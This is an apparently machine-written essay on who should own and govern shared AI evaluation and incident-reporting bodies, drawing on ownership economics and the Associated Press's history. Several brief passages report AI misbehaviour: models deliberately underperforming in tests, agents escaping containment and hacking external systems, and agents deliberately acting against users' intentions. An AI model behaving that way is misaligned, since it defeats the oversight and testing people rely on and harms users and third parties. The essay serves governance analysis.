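# Who should own and govern shared bodies for AI evaluation and incident reporting

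## What a shared body does and what makes its findings believable

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to learn what they can do, how they fail and what harm they might cause. The companies that develop the most capable models, here called labs, test their own products first. Outsiders do a growing share of the work. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, and nonprofits review the labs' risk reports.

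A shared body is an organisation that works for several labs at once and may evaluate their AI systems, write the tests, or collect reports of what went wrong. It could be controlled by the labs themselves, an independent nonprofit, a government agency or some mixture of these. The choice matters because most people who rely on the findings (regulators, insurers, business customers, the public) cannot check them. Credibility here means how far a body's verdict should change the beliefs of someone who cannot check it.

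### What outsiders cannot see

Members of the public who try to make a chatbot misbehave sometimes find real faults, but their tests are a poor guide to whether the model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. A lab may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company. It may withhold details of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because publishing them would also help people build one. And a capable model may deliberately do badly in a test. The labs' published results do not solve these problems, since outsiders rarely know the exact test conditions or whether the lab softened or left out a bad result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks, and that a reliable assessment may require access to training data or the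 model's internal workings.

A carefully worded public statement can leave out important information. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had read the private version. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a correction nobody without access could have made.

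Labs have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. By the time of that update, it had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Readers still have to trust someone under this arrangement, but it is now the evaluator rather than the lab.

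### Why one body for several labs

Each lab could hire its own evaluator, and some do, but one argument for a shared body is that it saves work. Brundage and colleagues point out that where a credible common assessment exists, a hospital or ministry that wants to use a model can rely on it instead of investigating the lab itself. A shared body also saves work for the evaluators. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a joint organisation of developers and evaluators. They listed six outside evaluators and complained that these seemed to work only on extreme risks. Six evaluators dealing separately with five labs would need thirty agreements on access and secrecy, but only eleven if they all dealt through a single intermediary.

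A shared body with one procedure could also make labs' results comparable. Two labs can both announce that a model passed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, even if they used different questions, amounts of effort and pass marks. A customer who cannot tell the claims apart has no reason to pay for the more careful one. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection: responsible labs bear the cost of caution while others make the same claims for less.

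A shared body will not necessarily compare the companies it assesses. In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between them. METR depended on good relations with all four. Readers got a picture of the industry but no ranking, which is much less than a shared body could in principle supply.

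The case for sharing is probably strongest for incidents. Suppose that a certain kind of failure occurs at random about once a year at each lab, and that engineers recognise a pattern only once they have three cases. One lab then has about an 8% chance of collecting three cases within a year, while five labs that pool their reports have about an 88% chance. These rates are invented, but older industries work on the same principle. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industrial operations gather reports of near-misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can look for root causes across many cases.

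Some AI failures already involve more than one company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from both OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of controlled environments during security tests and hacked other companies' systems. Either lab, seeing only its own case, might have thought it was a one-off. But the monitor classifies press articles, so it does little to capture incidents journalists have not heard about. METR learned more by asking the labs directly. Its assessment of four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported.

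### The four jobs

A shared body may hold any of four jobs, and people who argue about who should own it often have different ones in mind.

Writing tests and standards means deciding what counts as dangerous, which tasks measure it and what score is too high. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat this as separate from running the tests, though they concede that the boundary is not always clear. They distinguish four options for who writes the tests: a government, a government working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, or the labs.

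Running evaluations means applying the tests to a model or a company and interpreting the results. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a lab used in training. They use "audit" for a systematic examination that can include both and looks at the company's records and practices as well as its models.

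*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes and found that an institute that writes a test cannot necessarily run it. For an exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The researchers could not establish whether Kenya's institute could have repeated the evaluation alone.

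A body that collects incidents receives reports of harm and near-misses, investigates them and publishes what they have in common. It relies mostly on people to report their own mistakes, so it needs their trust in a way that an evaluator, which can look for problems itself, does not.

Enforcing rules means attaching consequences to a finding, such as a fine, a lost certificate, expulsion from a scheme or a blocked release. A body that only publishes cannot impose these, but its findings may prompt action by a regulator or customer who can.

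### The four forms

Economists define an organisation's owner as whoever holds both the right to control it and the right to its surplus. The candidate forms differ in who, if anyone, holds both rights.

- A lab cooperative is an organisation that the labs own and control and whose services they use. The nearest present-day example is the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, on whose behalf Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, addressed a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity.
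- An independent nonprofit has no owner in this sense, because the law forbids it to pay its surplus to the people who control it. METR is the example.
- A government agency answers to public officials and draws on the public budget. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, has tested models before release and, like its British counterpart, found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues.
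- A mixed form divides control between a private organisation and the state. The example for frontier AI is still a proposal: Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards, on the model of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

The four jobs need not all go to one type of body. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine regimes in other industries and recommended dividing the work between public and private bodies. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle tests of outputs and audits of security and governance. The drawback is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the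 work, as in nuclear safety.

### What credibility is made of

Readers who cannot check a shared body's verdict can still ask about the body itself, first of all whether it is competent. No candidate does especially well on competence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and labs seldom make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Simpler tasks also go wrong. Adan and colleagues report that in the joint exercise to which Kenya contributed, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Changing a body's owner would not fix these problems, though it may affect who is willing to work there.

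Even a competent evaluator can only guess without access to the models, internal documents and staff, and the computing power to run a test again. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled only a test's design were at most partly independent. The two projects with high independence also controlled the resources they ran on. Twelve cases prove little, and Adan and colleagues note that their definitions partly build in this link, but a supplier who can withdraw resources can still influence the work. Access also makes an evaluator a target, and labs will not share secrets with a body that cannot protect them. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models.

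A shared body's findings are also more believable if it is willing to publish bad news, and METR has shown some willingness to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said publicly that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) revised an earlier review of Anthropic, it published both versions with an account of the differences.

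However, reviewers with more access may be able to publish less of their evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on far deeper access. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers. Readers therefore had to take more of the better-informed assessment on trust.

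Last, the body has to keep operating after it publishes. It will need money, staff and access the following year, and everyone inside it knows that. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid awkward findings even when nobody censors them. METR was unusually frank about this in its assessment of the four labs, acknowledging that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. It also let any company leave silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew.

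### What a pass is worth

Simple arithmetic turns these qualities into a measure of credibility. Suppose a reader thinks, before any test, that a model is 80% likely to be safe. A strict body then examines it. This body passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the model passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

P(safe | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 97%.

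Now put a captured body in its place, one that the labs have steered towards their own interests. It passes 99% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones:

P(safe | pass) = (0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.792 / 0.932 ≈ 85%.

The reader started at 80%, so the captured body's approval has told them very little. The same sums for a thousand models, of which 800 are safe, look like this:

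| | Strict body | Captured body |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 800 | 760 | 792 |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 200 | 20 | 140 |
| Chance that a model is safe after a pass | 97% | 85% |
| Chance that a model is safe after a fail | 18% | 12% |

The bottom row can mislead. A fail from the captured body is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a fail from the strict one, because the captured body fails only the worst models. Someone who judged the two bodies by the failures they announce might therefore prefer the captured one. But it also passed 140 unsafe models, which nobody can count at the time.

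Nearly all of the difference comes from how the two bodies treat unsafe models. If the strict body passed 99% of safe models instead of 95%, the probability that a model it passed is safe would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In practice, readers don't know these rates and have to guess whether a pass came from a strict or a captured body. If the two seem equally likely, a pass raises the reader's estimate that the model is safe from 80% to about 91%. Even an honest evaluator's pass is therefore less informative when the evaluator can't show that it is honest.

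Ownership matters because it changes the share of unsafe models that pass, which is 10% in one case and 70% in the other. Poor competence and poor access can raise that share by accident, while reluctance to publish and fear of losing access raise it because somebody benefits. Any owner is content to see a safe model pass, but interests differ when a model is unsafe. The lab loses a launch if the model fails, while much of the harm from a wrong pass falls on other people. Whoever appoints the body's director and sets its budget has a large say in which of these counts for more.

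## Using the economics of ownership to choose an owner

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) uses one rule about costs to explain why many successful firms don't belong to investors. For example, farmers own the companies that market their grain, local hardware shops own the chains whose names they trade under, and policyholders own life insurers. Hansmann had ordinary firms in mind, so the rule needs some changes before anyone applies it to a body that tests AI.

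### A rule about costs

The right to control a firm and the right to its surplus usually go together, because people who run a firm but can't keep what it earns have little reason to run it well. Control here means a formal right, such as the right to elect the board, even if those who hold it rarely use it.

Although anyone could own a firm in principle, its owners are nearly always some of its patrons, meaning the people who deal with it as customers, suppliers, workers or lenders. Ordinary companies fit this pattern too, since their shareholders are the patrons who supply capital. Hansmann calls such a company "a capital cooperative, as it were".

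Patrons who don't own the firm have to rely on contracts, and contracts protect some of them badly. Ownership solves this for one class of patrons, because a firm has little reason to cheat its own owners. But owning a firm has costs of its own, and everyone outside the owning class still has to deal with the firm by contract. The best owner is the class j for which the total

T(j) = O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + … + C(n, j)

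is smallest. O(j) is the cost of ownership when class j owns the firm, and C(i, j) is the cost of contracting for class i when class j owns it.

At the start of the twentieth century, for example, farmers couldn't tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. To use invented numbers, if investors own the factory, ownership costs 1 and the farmers lose 8 through bad contracts, a total of 9. If farmers own it, ownership costs 3, because farmers have to agree with one another, and the people who lend them capital lose 2, a total of 5. So farmers should own the factory, and farmer-owned cooperatives did take over the trade. Later, partly because of federal disclosure rules, buyers could check the contents. If that cut the farmers' loss from 8 to 2, investor ownership would cost only 3 in total, and investor-owned firms did win the market back.

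The same could happen in AI evaluation. If methods improved until a customer could easily check a verdict, the tester's ownership would matter much less. Cotra's complaint that the field has no settled methods suggests this won't happen soon.

### What makes contracts and ownership expensive

Market power is the most familiar cost of contracting. Farmers who faced a few large grain buyers got poor prices, so they set up marketing cooperatives.

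Lock-in arises when a patron has invested in a relationship and can't easily leave it. Bank of America created the VISA card and licensed other banks to issue it. Many banks held back because they feared how Bank of America might treat them once they depended on its system. Bank of America eventually sold VISA to the banks that used it. The Associated Press similarly belongs to the newspapers it serves.

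Unequal information caused problems in the fertiliser market and worse ones in life insurance. A customer pays premiums for decades, and an insurer that takes big risks with the money may have nothing left when the customer dies. Only policyholder-owned companies managed to sell whole-life policies until American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century.

Hansmann thinks two costs of ownership, bearing risk and monitoring managers, matter less than one might expect. Families that own grain farms carry enormous undiversified risks, yet they still dominate the business in the United States. Scattered shareholders own many large firms even though they are bad at monitoring managers, while employees, who should be good at it, rarely own such firms.

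The third cost, collective decision-making, seems to be the one that rules out some forms of ownership. Owners who want different things spend time arguing and building coalitions, and may still decide badly. Marketing cooperatives therefore tend to stick to a single crop, although several crops would spread their risk. Some leading law firms used to divide their earnings among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels. When a firm has many owners, they nearly always have almost identical interests. Owners with very different interests can share a firm when there are only two or three of them, presumably because a group that small can negotiate.

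Hansmann infers most of this from which ownership forms survive in the market, and admits that rigorous measurement is scarce. This limits how well his reasoning applies to AI evaluators, which face no comparable market. METR or the US Commerce Department's testing centre could operate for years without anyone learning whether a different form would have done better.

### Firms without owners, and governments

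Some patrons badly need protection but can't organise themselves as owners. A person who gives Oxfam money to feed famine victims can't see what that gift paid for. An investor-owned Oxfam could keep most of the money, and donors who expected this would stop giving. But donors are too scattered, and come and go too often, to run the charity themselves.

Hansmann's answer is a nonprofit. The law bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to the people who control it. This non-distribution constraint leaves them with less to gain by cheating. Pride in the work and belief in the organisation's goals then have to replace profit as reasons to do the work well.

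Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, named three settings for the nonprofit form: payment on behalf of third parties, public goods, and complex personal services. A foundation that pays for tests of AI models fits the first two. It buys protection for strangers, and what the tests reveal about a model's dangers is useful to everyone, including people who paid nothing.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes this theory. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms, and that comparing how much managers of each would personally gain from cheating is the wrong method. This criticism is worth taking seriously in AI evaluation because the ban on distributing profits stops the director of a nonprofit evaluator from pocketing a surplus, but doesn't reduce the fear of losing next year's money and access.

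*Agents Without Principals* raises two more objections. With no shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become wasteful or spend money on projects that its patrons would refuse to fund if they could see them. Where several nonprofits do the same work, the nondistribution constraint can't help anyone choose between them, because it binds them all. Hansmann accepts a version of the first point. Nonprofit savings banks survived in the United States long after regulation and deposit insurance had removed the reason for them, because a nonprofit that breaks even can last indefinitely.

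*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that Hansmann conflates donors and customers. Some nonprofits serve donors and others serve customers, and the article limits the contract-failure argument to donors. This distinction is useful when designing a nonprofit evaluator. One funded by gifts resembles Oxfam, while one funded by fees from labs is closer to a club that provides its members with a service.

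The theory also fits governments, which Hansmann describes as "territorial consumer cooperatives". People who buy a house in a town are locked in to whoever provides its local services, so it makes sense for them to own the provider together, through their votes. Government ownership is especially attractive for AI evaluation because citizens who never bought anything from a lab but could suffer from its mistakes have a vote over a government agency, which they wouldn't have in a lab cooperative.

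Voters own a public agency only very weakly, because they choose a whole government every few years and AI testing is a tiny part of what it does. Hansmann puts municipalities on the border between cooperatives and nonprofits. But he also finds that weak owners can be good enough. Policyholders had almost no practical control over the early mutual life insurers, and customers still preferred these insurers to companies owned by somebody else. Having no rival owner who stood to gain at the policyholders' expense mattered much more than having policyholders supervise the company. If that carries over, a shared body could serve the public tolerably well even if the public hardly watches it, as long as nobody with an opposing interest controls it. This ownership is also limited by territory, since an American agency answers to American voters and people elsewhere use the same models.

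### What happens when members vote

In *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (1998), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore looked more closely at collective decisions by comparing two ways of governing a firm. In a nonprofit cooperative, consumers share ownership and have one vote each. Under outside ownership, an outsider makes all the decisions and keeps the surplus.

If the members of a cooperative all rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one. An outside owner usually does worse in that case, because it makes decisions to suit the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, rather than the average customer. Perfect competition reverses this result, because the outside owner then has to offer what customers want, while the cooperative can still fall short. If the cooperative has a cost advantage over the market, it can shelter its members from competition.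 A majority vote also tends to follow the median member, the one in the middle of the range, whose wishes may be far from the average.

Suppose seven labs share a cooperative and have to decide how strict its tests should be. Higher numbers are stricter, and the labs prefer levels of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 and 10. Level 2 beats every alternative in pairwise votes because it is the median preference. But suppose each lab's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it wanted, so that doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The level with the smallest total loss is the mean, which is 4.

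| Level the lab prefers | Loss at level 2 | Loss at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 49 | 25 |
| 10 | 64 | 36 |
| **Total** | **116** | **88** |

The vote picks the wrong level because the preferences are skewed, with five labs close together at the bottom and two far above them. Disagreement alone wouldn't cause this. If the seven labs wanted 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the median and the mean would both be 4. The result also depends on losses growing with the square of the distance from each lab's preferred level. If losses grew only in proportion to that distance, level 2 would be the best choice for the members as a group.

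This leaves out the public, which has no vote and might want level 12. On the same scale, its loss is 100 at level 2 and 64 at level 4. If the public's loss counted as much as the seven labs' losses combined, the best level would be 8. The labs would not reach that level by voting or by averaging their own preferred levels.

Hart and Moore's earlier article, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), found that cooperatives become less efficient relative to firms with outside owners as members' interests grow more skewed and as competition increases. Efficiency here means serving the firm's customers well. If the customers are labs, evaluators that compete for their business may well compete on leniency, and an outside owner who gives labs exactly what they want would then serve the public badly.

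### Side-bargains

Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objects that this picture of voting ignores the deals members can make with one another. If the units in the example are millions of dollars, moving from level 2 to level 4 saves the two strict labs $24 million and $28 million, or $52 million in all, and costs four of the others a total of $24 million. (The lab that wants level 3 is indifferent.) The strict labs could fully compensate those four and still be $28 million better off. They could also threaten to leave and start a stricter body of their own.

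Brokers and traders used to own most stock and futures exchanges, and their threats to leave play a large part in Pirrong's account of these exchanges. If an exchange paid equal dividends to all its members, brokers with high costs and little business would vote for a high fee on every trade, since their busier rivals would pay most of it and everyone would share the proceeds. If the efficient brokers can credibly threaten to set up their own exchange, the members may settle on a nonprofit one, which pays no dividends for them to fight over.

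In this model, the non-distribution constraint protects members from one another but does not protect their customers. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, was a nonprofit whose members took their profits through their own firms. It kept brokers' commissions fixed from its beginnings in 1792 until Congress stopped the practice in 1975. Anyone judging a shared AI body should therefore ask who appoints its board before being reassured by its nonprofit status.

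Pirrong recognises that bargains sometimes fail. One side may keep its promise first, only for the other to break its own, and members hide what a change would cost them. Exchanges built elaborate committees partly for this reason. At the seven American exchanges whose rules Pirrong examined, any change needed approval from the committee responsible for the subject, then the board, then usually the members, so nobody could easily undo a deal. Hart and Moore assume that members have private information and can't renegotiate after the event. They and Pirrong disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how much members know about each other. Seven labs are few enough to negotiate, but they are secretive rivals, and a lab that expects compensation for stricter tests has a strong incentive to exaggerate its costs.

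Even successful bargains may not help outsiders. If the seven preferences were instead 1, 1, 3, 9, 9, 9 and 10, a vote would pick level 9, while the mean would be 6. If the labs bargain well, the three lenient ones will pay the others to accept weaker tests, and the body will move further from the public's 12. Pirrong makes the general point that exchange rules that maximize members' joint wealth may harm customers.

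### What happened to the stock exchanges

From the 1990s many exchanges demutualised, changing from member-owned clubs into companies with outside shareholders. This is a reasonable test of the theories, since Hart and Moore had named the conditions under which it ought to happen.

The part about competition is well supported. Hansmann attributes the conversions to new trading technology, which gave members other places to trade and weakened the market power that had made member ownership worthwhile. *Firms, Nonprofits, and Cooperatives* (Herbst et al., 2016) gives a similar explanation and adds financial deregulation as a cause. In 1997, the Sydney Futures Exchange decided at the same time to demutualise and to replace its trading floor with computers.

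The part about skewed interests is harder to judge. Electronic trading divided the members at first, because floor traders stood to lose their livelihoods. Pirrong says the remaining members were more alike than before once the floor had gone, and points out that a trader at a screen can switch exchanges with a keystroke. If so, members were less locked in and no longer needed ownership to protect them. The exchanges may have converted for this reason, even if the median voter had not changed at any of them.

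Conversion did not clearly improve the service either. Diamond and Kuan (2011) argue in *Institutional Design and Market Efficiency* that the New York Stock Exchange judged quality better when it was a members' club. Its dominant members were underwriters, the banks that sell companies' new shares to the public. They earned more if the exchange listed sound companies with stable prices, so they investigated applicants and kept most of them out. In 2006 the exchange became a publicly traded company that earned its money from listing and trading fees. Diamond and Kuan report that the gap between its buying and selling prices then grew to resemble that of NASDAQ, a rival that traders had long controlled. They blame regulators for encouraging the competition that ended the club's dominance of trading.

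A single conversion, followed two years later by a financial crisis, is weak evidence, but it is probably the best historical argument that a members' club can be a strict examiner. However, the underwriters were examining other companies, and strict standards made them money, whereas the members of a lab cooperative would be examining themselves.

### People who buy nothing

Hansmann's sum includes only patrons' costs, which is a serious omission for AI because most of the people a shared body is meant to protect are not patrons. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a model helped to cause has probably never dealt with the evaluator that approved the model. The sum needs another term, E(j), for the harm to non-patrons when class j owns the body. Labs could have the lowest ownership and contracting costs of any candidate and still be the wrong choice if E(labs) is large.

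The usual case for customer ownership is weaker for AI evaluation. Farmers who owned a fertiliser factory had good reason to keep quality high, because they used the fertiliser and suffered when it was bad. A lab that buys a bad evaluation suffers only part of the damage, and may prefer a lenient one. Heath argues in *Are cooperatives more virtuous than corporations?* that cooperatives are good for their members but bring society few benefits beyond that. An evaluation cooperative owned by the labs may well serve them without doing much for the public.

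Research on public goods supports a different owner. Abrardi, Colombo and Mori discuss Besley and Ghatak's finding that a service of this kind should belong to the party that most values its wider effects. For AI safety, that is presumably the public, acting through a government or a nonprofit with the right mission. That party is harder to name in a real charter than in an economic model, because a government may care more about its national champions than about safety, and a nonprofit's board decides for itself what the public wants.

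Users who are easier to organise might take a share of control. Hospitals and insurers rely on evaluations, have money at stake and could fill seats on a board. Commodity exchanges offer a precedent, since large commercial users of futures were members of the major ones. Pirrong thinks their presence limited rules that hurt customers but did not eliminate them. Existing members may not want to admit users, however. American futures exchanges refused to admit farmers' cooperatives until a 1936 law forced them to.

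### The case for the labs

Labs have a better claim to ownership than this might suggest. They know more than anyone else about how their models work and fail, so they would be good at spotting a lazy or incompetent evaluator. Hansmann makes the same point about shopkeepers who jointly own the chain that supplies them, because they know the business, deal with head office constantly and suffer when it performs badly.

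Labs also control evaluators' access, which is very hard to specify in a contract. Each new model raises unforeseen questions about which internal systems an evaluator may see and what it may publish. A lab also can't take back secrets it has shared. VISA's history suggests that companies in this position may join a system they own after refusing to join one that somebody else controls. If labs show everything to a body they own, it could learn more than an independent body with limited access, even if it is less willing to publish what it learns.

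Finally, labs share a reputation. A disaster at one could bring new laws for all of them and frighten their customers, so each lab has a reason to care how careful the others are. This motive is stronger than public spirit, but cooperatives tend to disappoint here. Suppose launching a risky model is worth 150 to one lab, and the expected damage to the industry is 700, spread evenly over seven labs. The lab goes ahead because it gains 150 and bears only 100 of the damage. The other six lose 600 between them, so their cooperative ought to stop the launch.

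It is doubtful that a shared reputation would make ownership by AI developers work. Fast-food restaurants in a chain also share a reputation, since one dirty restaurant harms all the others, but they rarely own the chain collectively. According to Hansmann, this is probably because the chain must be ready to expel bad members, which co-owners used to equal treatment find very hard. Hardware shops can own their chain because it mostly buys and advertises for them and seldom has to punish anyone. An AI body that wrote guidance or pooled technical knowledge would be like the hardware chain. One that had to fail its members' models would be more like the fast-food chain, and rivals might also vote to block a launch for commercial reasons.

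A mixed form is meant to keep the labs' knowledge while giving someone else final authority. The best-known case is FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers under a government agency's supervision. Hansmann's finding that two or three very different owners can negotiate is mildly encouraging for this form, if industry and the state can each agree on a single position.

The table below applies the theory to all four forms. The ratings are rough judgements, and the last row covers the added term for people who have no dealings with the body.

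| Type of cost | Lab cooperative | Independent nonprofit | Government agency | Mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Low for labs, which set the terms | Low if labs can choose among several | High for labs if testing is compulsory | Medium; labs help write the rules |
| Lock-in | Low; labs control their own secrets | High; it needs access, and labs need its discretion | Medium; law can compel access and punish leaks | Medium; two organisations may hold the secrets |
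| Unequal information | Low for labs, high for readers | Medium; no profit from cheating, but readers can't check | Medium; legislators can ask questions, readers still can't check | Medium; the agency can check for readers |
| Risk-bearing | Low; labs can absorb losses | High; one lost funder may be fatal | Low, though budgets change with governments | Low if labs must pay a levy |
| Watching managers | Low; labs know the work | High; no owner has a stake | High; voters pay little attention | Medium; each side watches the other |
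| Collective decisions | High; interests differ and discipline is hard | Low; one small board decides | High; testing competes with every other public aim | High; either side can cause deadlock |
| Harm to outsiders | High; they have no vote | Medium; it depends on the board | Lower at home than abroad | Medium; it depends on how often the agency steps in |

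## A cooperative owned by the labs, and the record of news cooperatives

A body owned by the labs would probably serve them well, but it is less clear why anyone else should believe it. Outsiders did come to trust the Associated Press (AP), which competing American newspapers own jointly. In the 1940s, a federal court placed it "in the forefront in public reputation and esteem" among the country's news agencies. Some of what made that trust possible would carry over to a cooperative of labs, though probably not to the job of judging its members' models.

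### How the Associated Press works

AP began in 1846, when five New York newspapers paid for a pony express route through Alabama to get news of the Mexican War north faster than the post, according to NCBA CLUSA, an association of American cooperatives. The telegraph gave newspapers another reason to share news. New America's *A Different Kind of AP History* points out that if a telegraph office allowed each sender only 15 minutes, it made little sense to queue to send the same digest as the person ahead.

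By the 1940s more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945) describes how AP worked at the time. AP's own staff gathered some of the news, foreign agencies sent more, and members supplied the rest. Each member had to send in all the "spontaneous" news of its district promptly, but did not have to share stories it had found through its own enterprise. The board could fine or suspend a member that broke the rules, and the other members could expel it without appeal.

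AP aimed to make no profit and covered its costs by charging each member an assessment. *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts* (Le, 2024) divides this assessment into three parts. A member paid for its own local connection, split the cost of its telegraph circuit with the other newspapers on it, and contributed to general expenses in proportion to the population within ten miles. Membership became cheaper as AP grew. Le estimates from 1926 payments that when 10% more newspapers shared a bureau, each paid nearly 3% less.

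AP's members haven't always had equal votes in electing its board. In the 1940s a member got an extra vote for every $25 of AP bonds it held. Just 99 of the 1,247 members together held more than half of the bonds, and the bondholders' votes decided who became a director. Today AP's US newspaper members elect the board, according to AP's *Our people*. AP's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2012) report that members receive no dividends, so they benefit only through the service and its price. This is presumably why AP's *Our Purpose* says that AP has no owners, but its members still control it, and that control is what matters for credibility.

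### Why rivals accepted one supplier

Many of these newspapers competed for readers and detested each other's politics. They shared a supplier partly because, as the trial court in the 1945 case found, no newspaper could pay on its own to collect all the world's news, or even a substantial part of it. Members also still had plenty to compete over, since telegraphic news made up only about a quarter of a newspaper's editorial content, Le notes. A conservative paper and a liberal one could print the same AP report of a speech and then disagree about it on another page.

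Disagreements among AP's members probably made it more neutral, because a report that flattered one party would have annoyed every member that supported the other. The magazine America connects AP's "boring, reliable, factual news" with joint ownership, and contrasts it with United Press and William Randolph Hearst's International News Service, two rivals owned by newspaper magnates. In 1918 United Press announced the end of the First World War too early. That single error is weak evidence about the effects of ownership, but joint ownership plausibly gave AP an incentive to stay neutral.

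The members' opposing politics did not protect AP's reporting from bias on subjects where they agreed. *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* (Crane, 2020) recounts a long-running complaint that AP shared the pro-business bias of its large and profitable members. Critics such as Upton Sinclair accused it of passing off slanted stories, including some on labour disputes, as objective reporting. Democratic and Republican publishers were both employers. Labs that compete for customers may likewise all prefer light regulation and reassuring test results, in which case nobody on the board of a body they own would have a reason to object.

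### Keeping competitors out

Publishers cooperated partly to save money, but Silberstein-Loeb's history of the news agencies argues that they also did so to keep the news from their competitors. AP supplied only its members and forbade them to pass their spontaneous news to anyone else, and at first any member could veto a competitor's application. In 1900 the Supreme Court of Illinois, where AP was then incorporated, ruled these restrictions unlawful. According to the *Online Appendix* to Le's study, AP then dissolved the Illinois company and immediately set itself up in New York with the same name and members. A shared AI body could move in the same way unless its charter required an outsider's consent.

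In New York the veto became a "right of protest", which only a vote of four-fifths of all members could override. Le counts six such overrides. Fewer than 1% of the local markets AP served had more than one AP newspaper at any time. An applicant's best hope was that its competitors would waive this right. For example, according to the trial record reproduced in Lone Dissent, the members rejected a publisher called the Olmstead Company in April 1937, but the board admitted it nine months later, after the owners of two San Francisco newspapers waived their rights.

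The best-known victim was the *Chicago Sun*, which supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The *Chicago Tribune*, which hated the New Deal, was already a member of AP and kept it out. Crane reports that of the 65 American morning newspapers selling more than 50,000 copies a day, only the *Sun* was not an AP member. After complaints reached the Justice Department, AP softened its rules in 1942 so that a simple majority could admit a competitor. But the newcomer also had to pay 10% of all the regular assessments AP had collected from its competitors in that market since 1900. For a morning newspaper in New York, this came to $1,432,142.73.

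The government sued, and in 1945 the Supreme Court struck down the admission rules. It rejected several defences that a lab cooperative might use. Being a cooperative gave AP no immunity, since Congress had passed explicit laws when it wanted to exempt cooperatives. Good motives were no defence, and neither was excluded newspapers' ability to buy news elsewhere. AP could still restrict membership, but the applicant's local competitors could no longer impose conditions. Its by-laws also had to state that AP would ignore how admission would affect the applicant's ability to compete with existing members, a clause that a lab cooperative could copy almost word for word.

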